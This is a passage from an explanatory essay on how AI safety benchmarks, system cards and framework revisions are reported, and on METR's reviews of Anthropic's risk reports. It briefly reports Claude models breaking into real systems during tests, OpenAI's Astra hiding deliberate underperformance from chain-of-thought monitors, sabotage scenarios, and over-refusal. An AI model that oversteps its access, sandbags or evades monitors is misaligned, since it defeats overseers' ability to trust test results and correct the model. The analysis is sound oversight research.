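The first term of the Brier score is the calibration error. The second depends only on accuracy, and above 50% it shrinks as the model gets more answers right. A weak model that always assigns 60% confidence to its answers, and is right 60% of the time, is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.24. A stronger model that always assigns 100% confidence but is right only 80% of the time scores 0.20, which is better because lower is better, even though the model is overconfident. Among chat models, Ren and colleagues found a 95.5% correlation between accuracy and the Brier score, but only 20.1% between accuracy and a measure based on the first term alone. They accept that the Brier score works well for comparing calibration methods on a single model, but it is misleading when used to compare different models.

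### What a correlation cannot establish

A safety benchmark that correlates highly with general capability adds little information beyond capability scores. The property it measures can still be important. For example, people who ask a chatbot about their health need it to avoid common misconceptions, whether or not truthfulness rises with capability.

A low correlation with capabilities doesn't prove that a benchmark is good, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. A benchmark that scored models by coin toss would have a correlation near zero. A strongly negative correlation can make a benchmark as redundant as a strongly positive one, as with WMDP, where anyone who knows a model's capabilities score can largely predict its result. Ren and colleagues still class WMDP as hard to misuse, because a developer that simply trains a bigger model will get a worse score. Their classification is based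 on whether a developer can use a benchmark to look better than it should, rather than on how much a reader can learn from the score.

The coefficients are also less precise than they look. Even with 26 unrelated models, a measured correlation of 40% would be compatible with a true one anywhere from about zero to 70%, while one of 81% would imply at least 60%. The uncertainty is greater here because eight of the models were different sizes of the same model, Qwen 1.5. The results near 80% are still fairly secure, but the classification of those near 40% is not. The models also ranged from half a billion to 180 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. A benchmark whose scores track capability across that range may still reveal something else about two models of similar capability.

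Correlations do not show intent. Ren and colleagues suggest that companies report such scores to look responsible, that researchers label work as safety to win grants, and that work by well-known safety teams gets the label automatically. These explanations are plausible, but the study did not test them.

### Whether capability is itself safety

A more capable system can be safer. Waymo's cars are safe mostly because they drive well, and the fact that their lower crash rate comes from better driving is no reason to discount it. Similarly, a model that makes fewer mistakes about drug doses is safer for the people who rely on it.

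Ren and colleagues accept that more capable systems are less likely to cause random accidents, but argue that overall risk may not fall, because malicious users could do more harm with the same systems. Their WMDP and sycophancy results support this, since both worsened with capability. They also argue that if a property improves with scale anyway, safety researchers should work on problems that scale will not solve.

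The reply is strongest against a developer that claims credit for safety work. It is weaker as advice to someone choosing a model, who benefits from fewer errors whatever caused the improvement. It also doesn't show that total risk rises with capability. WMDP tests knowledge that might help an attacker, and estimating the resulting harm would require knowing how many attackers there are and what other obstacles they face. Developers design their own tests for dangerous capabilities to address that harm more directly.

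Both sides can agree on how a developer should report its results. If a new model scores higher on TruthfulQA, the developer can fairly say that the model repeats fewer misconceptions. To claim that its safety research caused the improvement, the developer should compare the model with others of equal capability, or with the same model before the safety training.

### Google's Gemma reports

Ren and colleagues name one developer, Google DeepMind, which in early 2024 released Gemma, a family of small models that anyone can download. Its report, *Gemma* (2024), concludes that the models "outperform competitors on 6 standard safety benchmarks". The report's table of safety results covers ten tests, including three that Ren and colleagues found to correlate strongly with capability: TruthfulQA, the gender bias test Winogender (75.6%), and half of the bias test BBQ (76.8%).

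BBQ consists of passages and questions about people from different social groups. In the ambiguous half, the passage does not contain the answer, and the model should say so instead of relying on a stereotype. In the disambiguated half, the passage contains the answer, so a model can do well just by reading carefully. According to Ren and colleagues, BBQ includes the disambiguated half as a point of comparison for the ambiguous half. Google listed both halves as safety results.

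| Model | BBQ, disambiguated half (higher is better) | Average toxicity of output (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1, 2 billion parameters | 53.9 | 7.03 |
| Gemma 1.1, 7 billion | 85.1 | 8.04 |
| Gemma 2, 2.6 billion | 69.3 | 8.16 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 82.7 | 8.25 |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 86.9 | 8.84 |

Google's follow-up report, *Gemma 2* (2024), has the same kind of table. In both families, the larger models scored far better on the disambiguated BBQ questions, but their output was slightly more toxic. A reader who looked only at the BBQ scores would conclude that bigger models are much safer.

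This is a documented but mild case of a developer presenting a capability-linked score as a measure of safety. The larger Gemma 1.1 model beat its Mistral rival on only one of the three capability-linked tests, by 0.6 points, so most of the claimed lead probably came from other tests, such as those for toxic language. Google also published results that selective reporting would have left out, where Gemma did worse, including the ambiguous half of BBQ, on which it scored 86 against Mistral's 98. Because anyone can download the models, outsiders could repeat the tests and reject the claim. Ren and colleagues included two Gemma models in their study.

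Developers still use benchmarks that track general capability as evidence of safety. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) checked the safety results published with recent commercial models. Accuracy on BBQ was the only bias benchmark given for OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 in February 2026, although researchers had reported in 2023 that BBQ was more closely related to reasoning than to bias.

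### What later researchers found

The 2024 coefficients come from models that are now far behind the best, and such coefficients change over time. Ren and colleagues thought some older robustness tests might once have measured something distinct, before stronger models made them indistinguishable from capability tests.

The best update comes from Desai and colleagues, who ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, dropped eight benchmarks whose rankings were unreliable, and checked whether tests of the same concept ranked models similarly. Accuracy rankings on BBQ, a bias benchmark, were closer to rankings on reasoning tests than to those on other bias tests, both for models released before October 2024 and for those released after. Rankings on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were also closer to capability rankings than to rankings on tests of other safety concepts, but by an average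 of only 4 percentage points. These results support Ren and colleagues' concern, though less strongly than their own most striking coefficients do.

Desai and colleagues also found a weakness that has little to do with capability. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a correlation of −42% between good results on the two kinds of test. A developer can therefore raise a model's score on harmful requests by making it refuse more requests of all kinds, and readers will notice only if the developer also publishes the score on harmless requests. Refusals can distort scores on other tests too. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 666 of 1,000 WMDP questions, and the researchers scored each refusal as a wrong answer. A low WMDP score can therefore mean either that a model lacks the knowledge or that it refused to answer.

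*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review led from the University of Oxford, suggests that safety benchmarks are poor for a more ordinary reason than developers' need to persuade. The team searched 46,114 papers from leading conferences and had 29 experts examine the 445 that introduced a relevant benchmark for language models. The experts checked construct validity, meaning whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure.

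- About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested.
- Only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models.
- About 53% offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure.
- Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

Only 8% of the benchmarks concerned alignment, the effort to make models behave as people intend. Most of the others tested abilities such as reasoning or programming, and they had the same faults. Weak tests are therefore common even where nobody is trying to make a product look safe, which favours the explanation that abstract properties are hard to measure. That difficulty does not explain why a developer keeps using a particular test after others have exposed its faults.

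### Whether scores predict behaviour in use

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% tested only risks their creators had defined in advance, and 79% relied mainly on pass or fail rates. Only 36 distinguished between more and less severe harm.

They also showed why risks can be very different even when scores are similar. For four kinds of harmful request, they multiplied the share that Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, did not refuse by the frequency of such requests in a collection of real conversations. This gives a rough estimate of how often the model would comply.

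| Type of request | Refused in the test | Such requests per 100,000 | Not refused, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 50 | 1 |
| Hate or toxicity | 95.1% | 140 | 7 |
| Violence or extremism | 80.6% | 790 | 153 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5,930 | 901 |

The last column applies their formula directly. The figures in their own table for violence (1,150) and sexual content (120) do not follow from it. The model refused more than 80% of requests in every category, but the expected number of failures differs across categories by a factor of about 800. The estimate assumes that real requests are as easy to recognise as those in the test and that all failures are equally serious.

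Companies often wrap a model in software that splits a task into parts and passes them to the model separately. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports that one simple arrangement of this kind caused one additional benchmark failure in every 14 cases. But the arrangement explained only 0.5% of the variation in results, whereas the choice of benchmark explained 15.1%. A developer choosing which benchmark to publish therefore has more influence over how safe its model looks than a customer changing the software around it.

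A score can also reflect filters outside the model. In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both got perfect scores, but only because their developers' filters blocked every harmful prompt before it reached the model. The filters protect customers who use the filtered service, but the scores provide no evidence about how either model would behave without them. Safety scores also don't always rise with capability. In the same tests, the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 scored 0.48, while a related model without reasoning training scored 0.52.

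Some benchmarks can be passed without any understanding of safety. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026) examines six tests that ask models to judge whether the situation in a picture makes a request unsafe. In one of them, a rule based only on image file size was right 82.3% of the time and matched or beat six of seven commercial models. After the researchers corrected the files, the rule did no better than chance. The original test was not severe by Mayo's standard, because a system that ignored what the picture showed could pass it.

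None of this is direct evidence about harm to users. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) proposes a way to compare models where no suitable test exists, using the example of a Norwegian public agency choosing a model to advise citizens. The method can show that a score responds to the behaviour in question and not to noise, but the paper states that this does not prove the score reflects safety in the agency's actual use. To learn that, the agency would have to record what goes wrong after it starts using the model and compare the record with the score.

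## What AI developers' reports on dangerous capabilities show

Developers of the most capable models test how much a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a company's network. They publish the results of these dangerous-capability evaluations in a system card, also called a model card or model report, which normally comes out with the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long and covers chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, hacking, responses to harmful requests, the model's behaviour when it works on its own, and ordinary measures of ability.

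Developers write system cards partly to persuade. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, write that such reports build public trust by providing evidence for safety claims, and that they let outsiders examine the methods. The developer usually chooses the tests, runs most of them and decides what the results mean.

### Four links between a score and a safety claim

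A system card often claims that a model can't do something dangerous, or can't do it well enough to matter. Supporting such a claim requires four connected pieces of evidence.

1. A test result. The developer reports what it tested and how the model scored.
2. Adequate elicitation. Elicitation is the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability, for example by giving it tools, time and several attempts. Without that effort a capable model can look weak.
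3. A threshold fixed in advance. Before seeing the score, the developer states what score would count as dangerous.
4. An argument from the result to real-world risk. Answering questions about viruses is different from growing one, so the developer has to explain what the score implies about harm.

By Mayo's standard, a low score is good evidence of safety only if a dangerous model would probably have scored higher. Weak elicitation breaks that condition because it lowers dangerous models' scores too. A developer that picks its threshold after testing can set it just above the model's score.

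Showing that a model has crossed a danger threshold takes less evidence than showing that it hasn't. If a model crosses the threshold even with weak elicitation, better elicitation would only take it further past.

### The reports of spring 2025

In June 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, examined reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In his AI Lab Watch article, *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, he argued that the companies rarely explained why their results, which often looked strong, meant that the models were safe.

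OpenAI's report on its o3 model lacked the fourth link. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of giving beginners real help with making known biological weapons, an ability it classes as high risk. It reported four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. OpenAI thought o3 was close to the ceiling of one test, and o3 matched or substantially beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI did not explain why a model with those scores still fell short of the high-risk threshold, or what scores would have crossed it. There may have been a good reason, since a novice with expert answers still has to do the laboratory work, but readers could not assess it because OpenAI did not give it.

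Anthropic's results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet may reflect weak elicitation. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic reported a score of 0.24 for this model and 0.21 for its predecessor. METR, an independent evaluator, had earlier reported 0.51 for the predecessor. That gap of 0.30 is ten times the improvement Anthropic reported between the two models. Anthropic noted that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, but did not show how much of the gap came from elicitation. If most of it did, the score of 0.24 was weak evidence of what the newer model could do.

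The number of attempts a model gets affects its score as much as the tools it is given. Anthropic once planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries. A model that solves each task one time in ten would score 10% with a single attempt and 65% under that rule. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its test of AI research skill, then about 0.72 after allowing several attempts.

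AI Lab Watch describes these examples as cherry-picked, because companies published too little for a systematic analysis. In one example, Meta inferred from low scores that its models lacked dangerous hacking skills. Other researchers repeated some of the tests with better elicitation, and one score rose from 5% to 100%. Meta was still right that its model wasn't dangerous, but the low scores were not good evidence for that.

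### Systematic comparisons

Reed and colleagues did a more systematic analysis in October 2025. They compared the same three developers' reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM, a standard that all three developers had helped to write for reporting chemical and biological tests. For most tests, two of the researchers independently judged whether the report fully met, partly met or failed each criterion. The group settled disagreements together and sent its judgements to the companies for comment.

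Each of 16 of the 23 criteria was at least partly met by one or more reports. No report met the other seven, which included giving an example question, describing elicitation in full and stating what evidence would have changed the conclusion. The last two correspond to the second and third links. Individual tests met fewer criteria. The best-documented test in the o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 that applied to it, and the best-documented test in the Gemini report at least partly met 5 of 19.

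Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all used a version of the same virology test. Google gave margins of error but no human scores, while the other two gave human scores but no labelled margins of error. These differences suggest a lack of common reporting habits more than a shared effort to hide bad news.

Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that the new model was better but not how good it was. Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts and found that Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. On the virology test, however, the experts had answered a harder version.

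The format of a question can also hide progress. OpenAI gave its models the virology test as ordinary multiple choice, and o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. When the test's creators later required models to pick every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. They published this method only after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI could not have been expected to follow it.

Reports can also come late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a safety report. Critics called this a breach of the company's public commitments, according to Fortune (2025). The report that Reed and colleagues examined came out on 27 June.

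Outside the leading companies, developers document safety much less thoroughly than engineering. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) read 100 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where people share models. More than 90% described the model's architecture, computing needs and test scores, while about 65% mentioned safety testing, often superficially. Most of these cards describe ordinary models, so they are weak evidence about frontier developers.

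Mamirov and colleagues also had three language models score public documentation for 50 AI systems, including those of the leading companies. Documentation of deceptive behaviour lost 148 of a possible 200 points across the 50 systems, though some of them work with images, and testing those for deception may make little sense. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80% overall. But the method measures whether information is present and detailed, not whether it supports a claim, so the o3 report could score well and still lack an argument.

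### Anthropic's biology claim in September 2026

Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 is much more informative than the reports of 2025. It distinguishes two levels of chemical and biological danger. A model at CB-1 could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known weapons, and Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as CB-1. A model at CB-2 could replace the world-leading specialists whose scarcity is now the main barrier to developing new weapons. Anthropic concludes that Mythos 5.1 has not reached CB-2.

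| Automated test | Anthropic's benchmark for notable ability | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Virology questions with images | Expert average, 0.221 | 0.58 |
| Getting past the screening of DNA orders | All 10 pathogens by at least one method | 1 of 10 |
| Modelling and designing RNA sequences | Better than 75% of 57 skilled people | Exceeded |
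| Predicting which altered shells of a harmless virus will assemble | Score of a specialised protein model | Exceeded |

The results mostly suggest danger. Only the last two tests are relevant to CB-2, and Mythos 5.1 exceeded the benchmark in both. In one of its eight runs at the RNA task, it also made better predictions than the best human participant. Anthropic calls both tests necessary but insufficient signs of the relevant skills, so the high scores do not establish that the model has those skills, although low scores would have been reassuring.

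The case that the model falls short of CB-2 depends on expert judgement. Specialists worked through weapons scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 to 4, where 4 means rare insights like those of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median rating was 2. Two of three chemists thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it 0. Nobody gave it a 4. Reviewers found that it rarely had new ideas, sometimes got scale wrong by a factor of ten or more, and presented guesses as figures. Users without the expertise to challenge these errors tended to carry them forward. Because only an expert can catch its mistakes, the model is a poor replacement for one. Anthropic therefore supplies the kind of argument that OpenAI omitted for o3.

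Another exercise, which directly tested whether the model could make up for missing expertise, weakens that argument. Teams of biologists, working with specialists in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Graders could not reliably tell the plans of plant-disease specialists from those of general microbiologists, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. The plant-disease specialists were not world-leading, and planning a defence is different from making a weapon, but Anthropic agrees that the generalists largely overcame their lack of expertise.

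Anthropic had mixed success in eliciting the model's full capabilities. For the expert exercises, it mostly used a version without safeguards, which reduced refusals, and gave it web search and research tools. But Anthropic suspects that this version shows the disqualifying weaknesses more strongly than the released model, and says this modestly lowers its confidence. On the RNA task, Mythos 5.1 also improved on every measure when it had 24 hours instead of two and could read graded reports of earlier attempts.

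The threshold is the weakest part of the assessment because Anthropic set benchmarks for the automated tests and a rating scale for the experts, but does not state which combination of results would have put the model at CB-2. The threshold's definition had also changed recently. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for novel weapons among the changes to its policy.

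Anthropic's conclusion is plausible, and the company reduced the potential harm from an error by giving Mythos 5.1 stronger biological safeguards than it gives weaker models. But outsiders cannot derive the conclusion from the published scores, so they have to trust the judgement of Anthropic and a panel of experts it worked with. Anthropic released the next version in November, again in two forms, one with strong safeguards for the public and a less restricted one for vetted organisations, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

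### OpenAI, Google and xAI

OpenAI made the opposite kind of claim about hacking. In August 2026 it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out "critical" ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) confirmed the rating in September. OpenAI explains that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Weak elicitation could not have produced that finding, and OpenAI had published its framework for such ratings in 2023, long before it built the model.

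The claim that OpenAI's safeguards make Astra safe enough to release now needs all four links. Here the attackers' effort takes the place of elicitation. Two choices make OpenAI's tests harder to pass: it tested the model without its outer layers of protection, and it took half the prompts in its fixed tests from an automated attacker that it had not used in training.

The number of attempts matters here too. In OpenAI's tests, resistance to hidden instructions in web pages and other outside material rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. If those rates applied independently to each attempt, an attacker's chance of getting through at least once in 100 tries would have fallen from 98% to 19%. In another set of tests, OpenAI accounts for this by counting the model as successful only if it withstands every attempt. Whether a rate is good enough depends on how many people attack the model and what they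 could do if they succeeded.

Google DeepMind uses an intermediate level as a warning. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the company's alert threshold for hacking but not its Critical Capability Level. A warning level is sensible when elicitation is uncertain, because testers can underestimate a model somewhat and still notice it approaching the danger level. It works only if the gap between the two levels is larger than the likely underestimate. The rise from 0.15 to 0.72 in Google's own earlier test shows how large an underestimate can be. Readers therefore need to know how far below the critical level the model scored and how hard the testers tried, as well as which levels it passed, before they rely on the claim that it is below the critical level.

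More developers now report such tests. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (July 2025) listed no biological or chemical tests for the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (April 2026) covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, along with hacking and harmful manipulation.

### Thresholds that change without notice

Developers set their thresholds in safety frameworks, which also commit them to running certain tests and to taking certain steps if a model crosses a threshold. Setting a threshold in advance is much less useful if the developer can later move it without readers noticing. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measured how often that happens.

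Zhu collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks and traced 710 commitments from one version to the next. A change counted as material if it altered, for example, a commitment's scope, threshold or how binding it was. Zhu then asked whether a reader of only the developer's own account of the revision would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction. Eight of the revisions came with such an account, and those eight revisions contained 392 material changes.

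| What the developer's account told readers | Changes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| That the commitment, or its type, had changed, and in which direction | 140 | 36% |
| The commitment or its type, but not the direction or substance | 134 | 34% |
| Nothing | 118 | 30% |

Developers failed to announce 64% of the changes on a strict reading and 30% on a lenient one. Counting changed sections instead of single commitments lowers these figures to 49% and 20%. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions, which contained another 88 material changes.

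Three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. On the strict reading, developers left 70% of these unannounced, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment. For example, Google DeepMind defined a danger level for automated AI research as a substantial acceleration, "e.g. 2x", over the pace of 2020 to 2024. It later dropped the "2x" example and changed the baseline to "historical rates", but announced that it had sharpened its capability levels.

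Anthropic has the best record of publishing marked-up comparisons, which let readers see every edit. It published them for five of its seven revisions, but not for the largest, which made 86 material changes. Its written account of that revision omitted 27 of those changes.

A serious weakness of the study is that Anthropic's Claude models helped with the first round of coding and did all the reliability checks, and no person other than Zhu coded the changes independently. The models often disagreed with Zhu about whether a change was fully or only partly announced, so the 64% is less reliable than the 30%.

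The persuasion thesis predicts this greater silence about weakened commitments. However, Zhu does not infer intent and suggests that the people who write these accounts may simply champion whatever is new.

### Secrecy and an immature science

Developers have good reasons to withhold details of their elicitation methods, which could help an attacker or be commercially valuable. Reed and colleagues accept both reasons, and suggest that developers show the full details to an independent third party who can vouch for them publicly. They also suggest publishing an example question with only the sensitive words removed, as OpenAI did in 2024.

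Secrecy could explain why details about prompts and tools are missing. It does not explain why Google left out human scores that it could have taken from published papers, or why OpenAI did not state which results would have changed its mind about o3, since knowing that threshold would help an attacker very little.

The other defence is that the science of evaluation is young. Nobody knows exactly what score on a written test corresponds to a working weapon, so a developer may reasonably weigh many kinds of evidence together. Reed and colleagues agree that binding thresholds may be premature, but they ask developers to publish in advance an indicative set of results that would suggest a substantially higher risk.

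Tests also become obsolete quickly. Anthropic did not run its older automated tests of AI research skill on Mythos 5.1, because recent models had beaten the best human scores on many of them. Once every new model passes a test, developers cannot use it to show that any of them is safe and have to rely on judgement instead.

How a developer retires its tests provides some evidence about its aims. Anthropic said of Claude 3.7 Sonnet that one set of biology tests had become too easy for the results to rule out danger. According to AI Lab Watch, Anthropic's next report left out this warning and stated that its models scored below the threshold. That favours the persuasion thesis. In 2026 Anthropic did the reverse, announcing that it would drop the DNA-screening test, the only test in the table with a reassuring result. Anthropic doubted that the scores reflected whether the designs would work.

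### Damaging findings that developers published

Developers also publish results that hurt them. OpenAI's announcement about Astra is an ambiguous example, because a rating of "critical" for hacking may worry regulators but also advertises a powerful product. OpenAI's findings on monitoring are clearer evidence. It reported that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling its chain of thought, the written reasoning that monitors read for signs of misbehaviour, and that Astra could underperform undetected when testers told it to.

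That finding also affects the second link, because if a model can hide deliberate underperformance, testers cannot be sure that a low score reflects low ability. OpenAI saw this behavior mainly when it had instructed the model to evade monitoring. Its other tests suggested that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break safety restrictions.

Anthropic provides the strongest counterexample to the persuasion thesis. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, it disclosed four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic explained that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. It judged their behaviour misaligned because they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but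 it found no attempt at concealment.

These disclosures embarrassed a company that markets itself on safety, and they led it to revise its risk rating. In the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low instead of very low, citing greater uncertainty after the incidents. A developer interested only in acceptance would probably have said less. The revision also shows that the earlier rating was too confident, which readers of the earlier cards had little way of knowing.

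### What the law now requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework. If they materially modify it, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. They may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe and justify the redactions.

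The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, and companies sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must review their safety framework at least once a year and send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days, with a changelog stating how and why the framework changed. They must also give the AI Office a report on each model. They need to publish summaries of the framework and model reports only where that is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks.

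Zhu argues that both sets of rules require the wrong document. They require a justification for changing a framework, which a developer can write without listing the commitments it weakened. In the three revisions completed before the California law took effect, 60% of changes were unannounced, compared with 67% in the five completed afterward. Eight revisions are too few to judge the law's effect, but they show no sign of improvement.

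Zhu proposes that developers list every material change and its direction. Anthropic already does this in part in a separate compliance framework, which includes an itemised changelog covering four versions. However, it has removed the three earlier versions from its website, so readers cannot check the changelog against them.

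## An outside evaluator's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Besides system cards, Anthropic publishes risk reports, in which it argues that its models are unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe. Since 2025 it has let METR, the non-profit evaluator, examine confidential material behind several of these reports and publish its own reviews. METR has agreed each time that the risk was low. But in May 2026 it judged that Anthropic's evidence did not establish that the risk was low, and in November it found that the company had understated how fast its research was accelerating.

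### Access, money and the right to publish

METR takes no payment for its risk assessments. It relies mainly on donations, has never accepted money from AI companies, and refuses gifts that employees of the leading ones make or direct. The companies do give it access to their models and a large amount of free usage, which it uses for evaluations and for its other research and engineering.

Anthropic writes in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR takes no money, but hardly any evaluator could be fully independent operationally, because only the developer can give access to its internal records. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR has acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions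 could affect its future access.

The terms have changed from one review to the next.

| Date of review | What METR could examine | Anthropic's power over the text |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | The full report, an internal review of it, written answers, one interview with an employee | Could check the text before publication, to prevent leaks; made no changes |
| May 2026 | A confidential supplement, the questions in a staff survey, summaries of follow-up conversations | Could redact the review or veto it; did neither |
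| November 2026 | Internal benchmark scores, data on computing and staffing, about 15 interviews | Could redact any non-public information; redacted a great deal |

A veto can affect what readers learn even if the company never uses it, because readers would not see a review that the company had blocked. In May Anthropic reduced this problem by letting METR say publicly, throughout the process, that a review was under way. If no review had appeared, outsiders could have drawn conclusions from its absence, as the buyers do in Grossman's and Milgrom's models. METR still wanted to remove the veto and limit companies to redactions.

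### The pilot of October 2025

The first report was about sabotage, which Anthropic defined as autonomous actions by a misaligned model that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic considered nine ways Claude Opus 4 might do this, such as poisoning the training data of later models, and concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible.

According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared a draft with METR on 20 August, with and without its planned redactions. METR then asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, such as that it knew of no unusual ability or method that METR had not heard about. To check for misrepresentation, METR also asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. Anthropic asked for volunteers and let METR contact other staff privately. By the time of publication,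 METR had interviewed only one person, who did not substantially contradict the company. METR could not publish the company's answers.

Anthropic first told METR that its training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the risk report. METR attributed the first answer to miscommunication inside the company, so the review caught an error that apparently nobody was trying to hide.

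METR also assessed the redactions on behalf of readers who could not see the redacted text. It found them small, clearly marked and justified, since the removed details about training would plausibly help competitors. An earlier draft of its review listed 23 issues, six of them significant. The published version lists 12, three of them significant, and some of those are new, so Anthropic's revisions and answers must have dealt with many of the original issues.

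When METR announced the review, it acknowledged the weakness of the process, writing that its practices "would not be robust to a developer trying to game the review". For many claims, it had to assume that Anthropic was answering in good faith. It could not directly verify some of the figures it received, and a single interview is a limited check on a whole company. The review was likely to expose a poor argument and had some chance of exposing an honest mistake, but it might well have missed a careful lie.

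Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team reviewed the report in parallel with METR. The team too accepted the company's estimate of the risk while doubting some of the evidence and arguments. Employees know better than outsiders where the weak points are, but outsiders like METR don't work for the company whose claims they are judging. The agreement between the two reviews counts for more than either review alone, though METR's opinion was not wholly separate, because it had read a draft of the internal review early in its own work. Anthropic published both reviews and said it largely agreed with them.

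In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. It again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, but said several of the supporting claims were weak without more analysis and experiments. It added that it was more confident because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic could not have had that evidence when it decided to release the model.

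### A survey of 16 people

METR's next review, in May, covered another danger posed by the same model. A model that could do research without people might greatly speed up the development of AI or weapons. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued, in four steps, that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low.

1. Opus 4.6 cannot easily replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic.
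2. It therefore cannot fully automate AI research.
3. AI research is an early proxy for other fields, so a model that cannot automate it cannot yet automate dangerous research elsewhere.
4. The risk is therefore very low.

The first step relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because models had reached the top of most of Anthropic's automated tests. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it. Anthropic reported that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined."

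METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes the survey behind that sentence. The most reassuring answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". All 16 people would have chosen it whether they privately put the chance at 40% or at 0.1%, so even a unanimous result would have been poor evidence that the risk was very low. METR suggested adding an option below 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

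The result was not unanimous at first, as five of the 16 had chosen a more worrying answer. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR objected that the company had followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, and that employees might feel more pressure in a conversation than in a survey. If the question misled five people in one direction, it could also have misled some of the other 11 in the opposite direction, and these follow-ups would not have found them. Retesting only after a failure has the same effect. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but it had received only summaries of the conversations.

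One of the five never directly said that the model fell short of the threshold. Anthropic believed this person had clearly been answering a different question, so it counted the missing answer as a "no". An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50% after the follow-ups and one did not directly answer. METR's original review classed the miscount as a significant issue. METR also wrote a second version that assumed Anthropic would correct the sentence, and published both so readers could see the error and the planned correction.

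METR treated two other faults as minor. The first was wording that might lead people to underrate the model. Staff could see from the survey's title and opening lines that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had reached a higher danger level, and the key question appeared in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. The second was the small sample. Even if the 16 respondents had been a random sample of researchers and had all dismissed the risk, about 17% of their colleagues could have disagreed without making that result very surprising. METR's own trials with software developers had also made it sceptical more generally that people can judge how AI affects their work.

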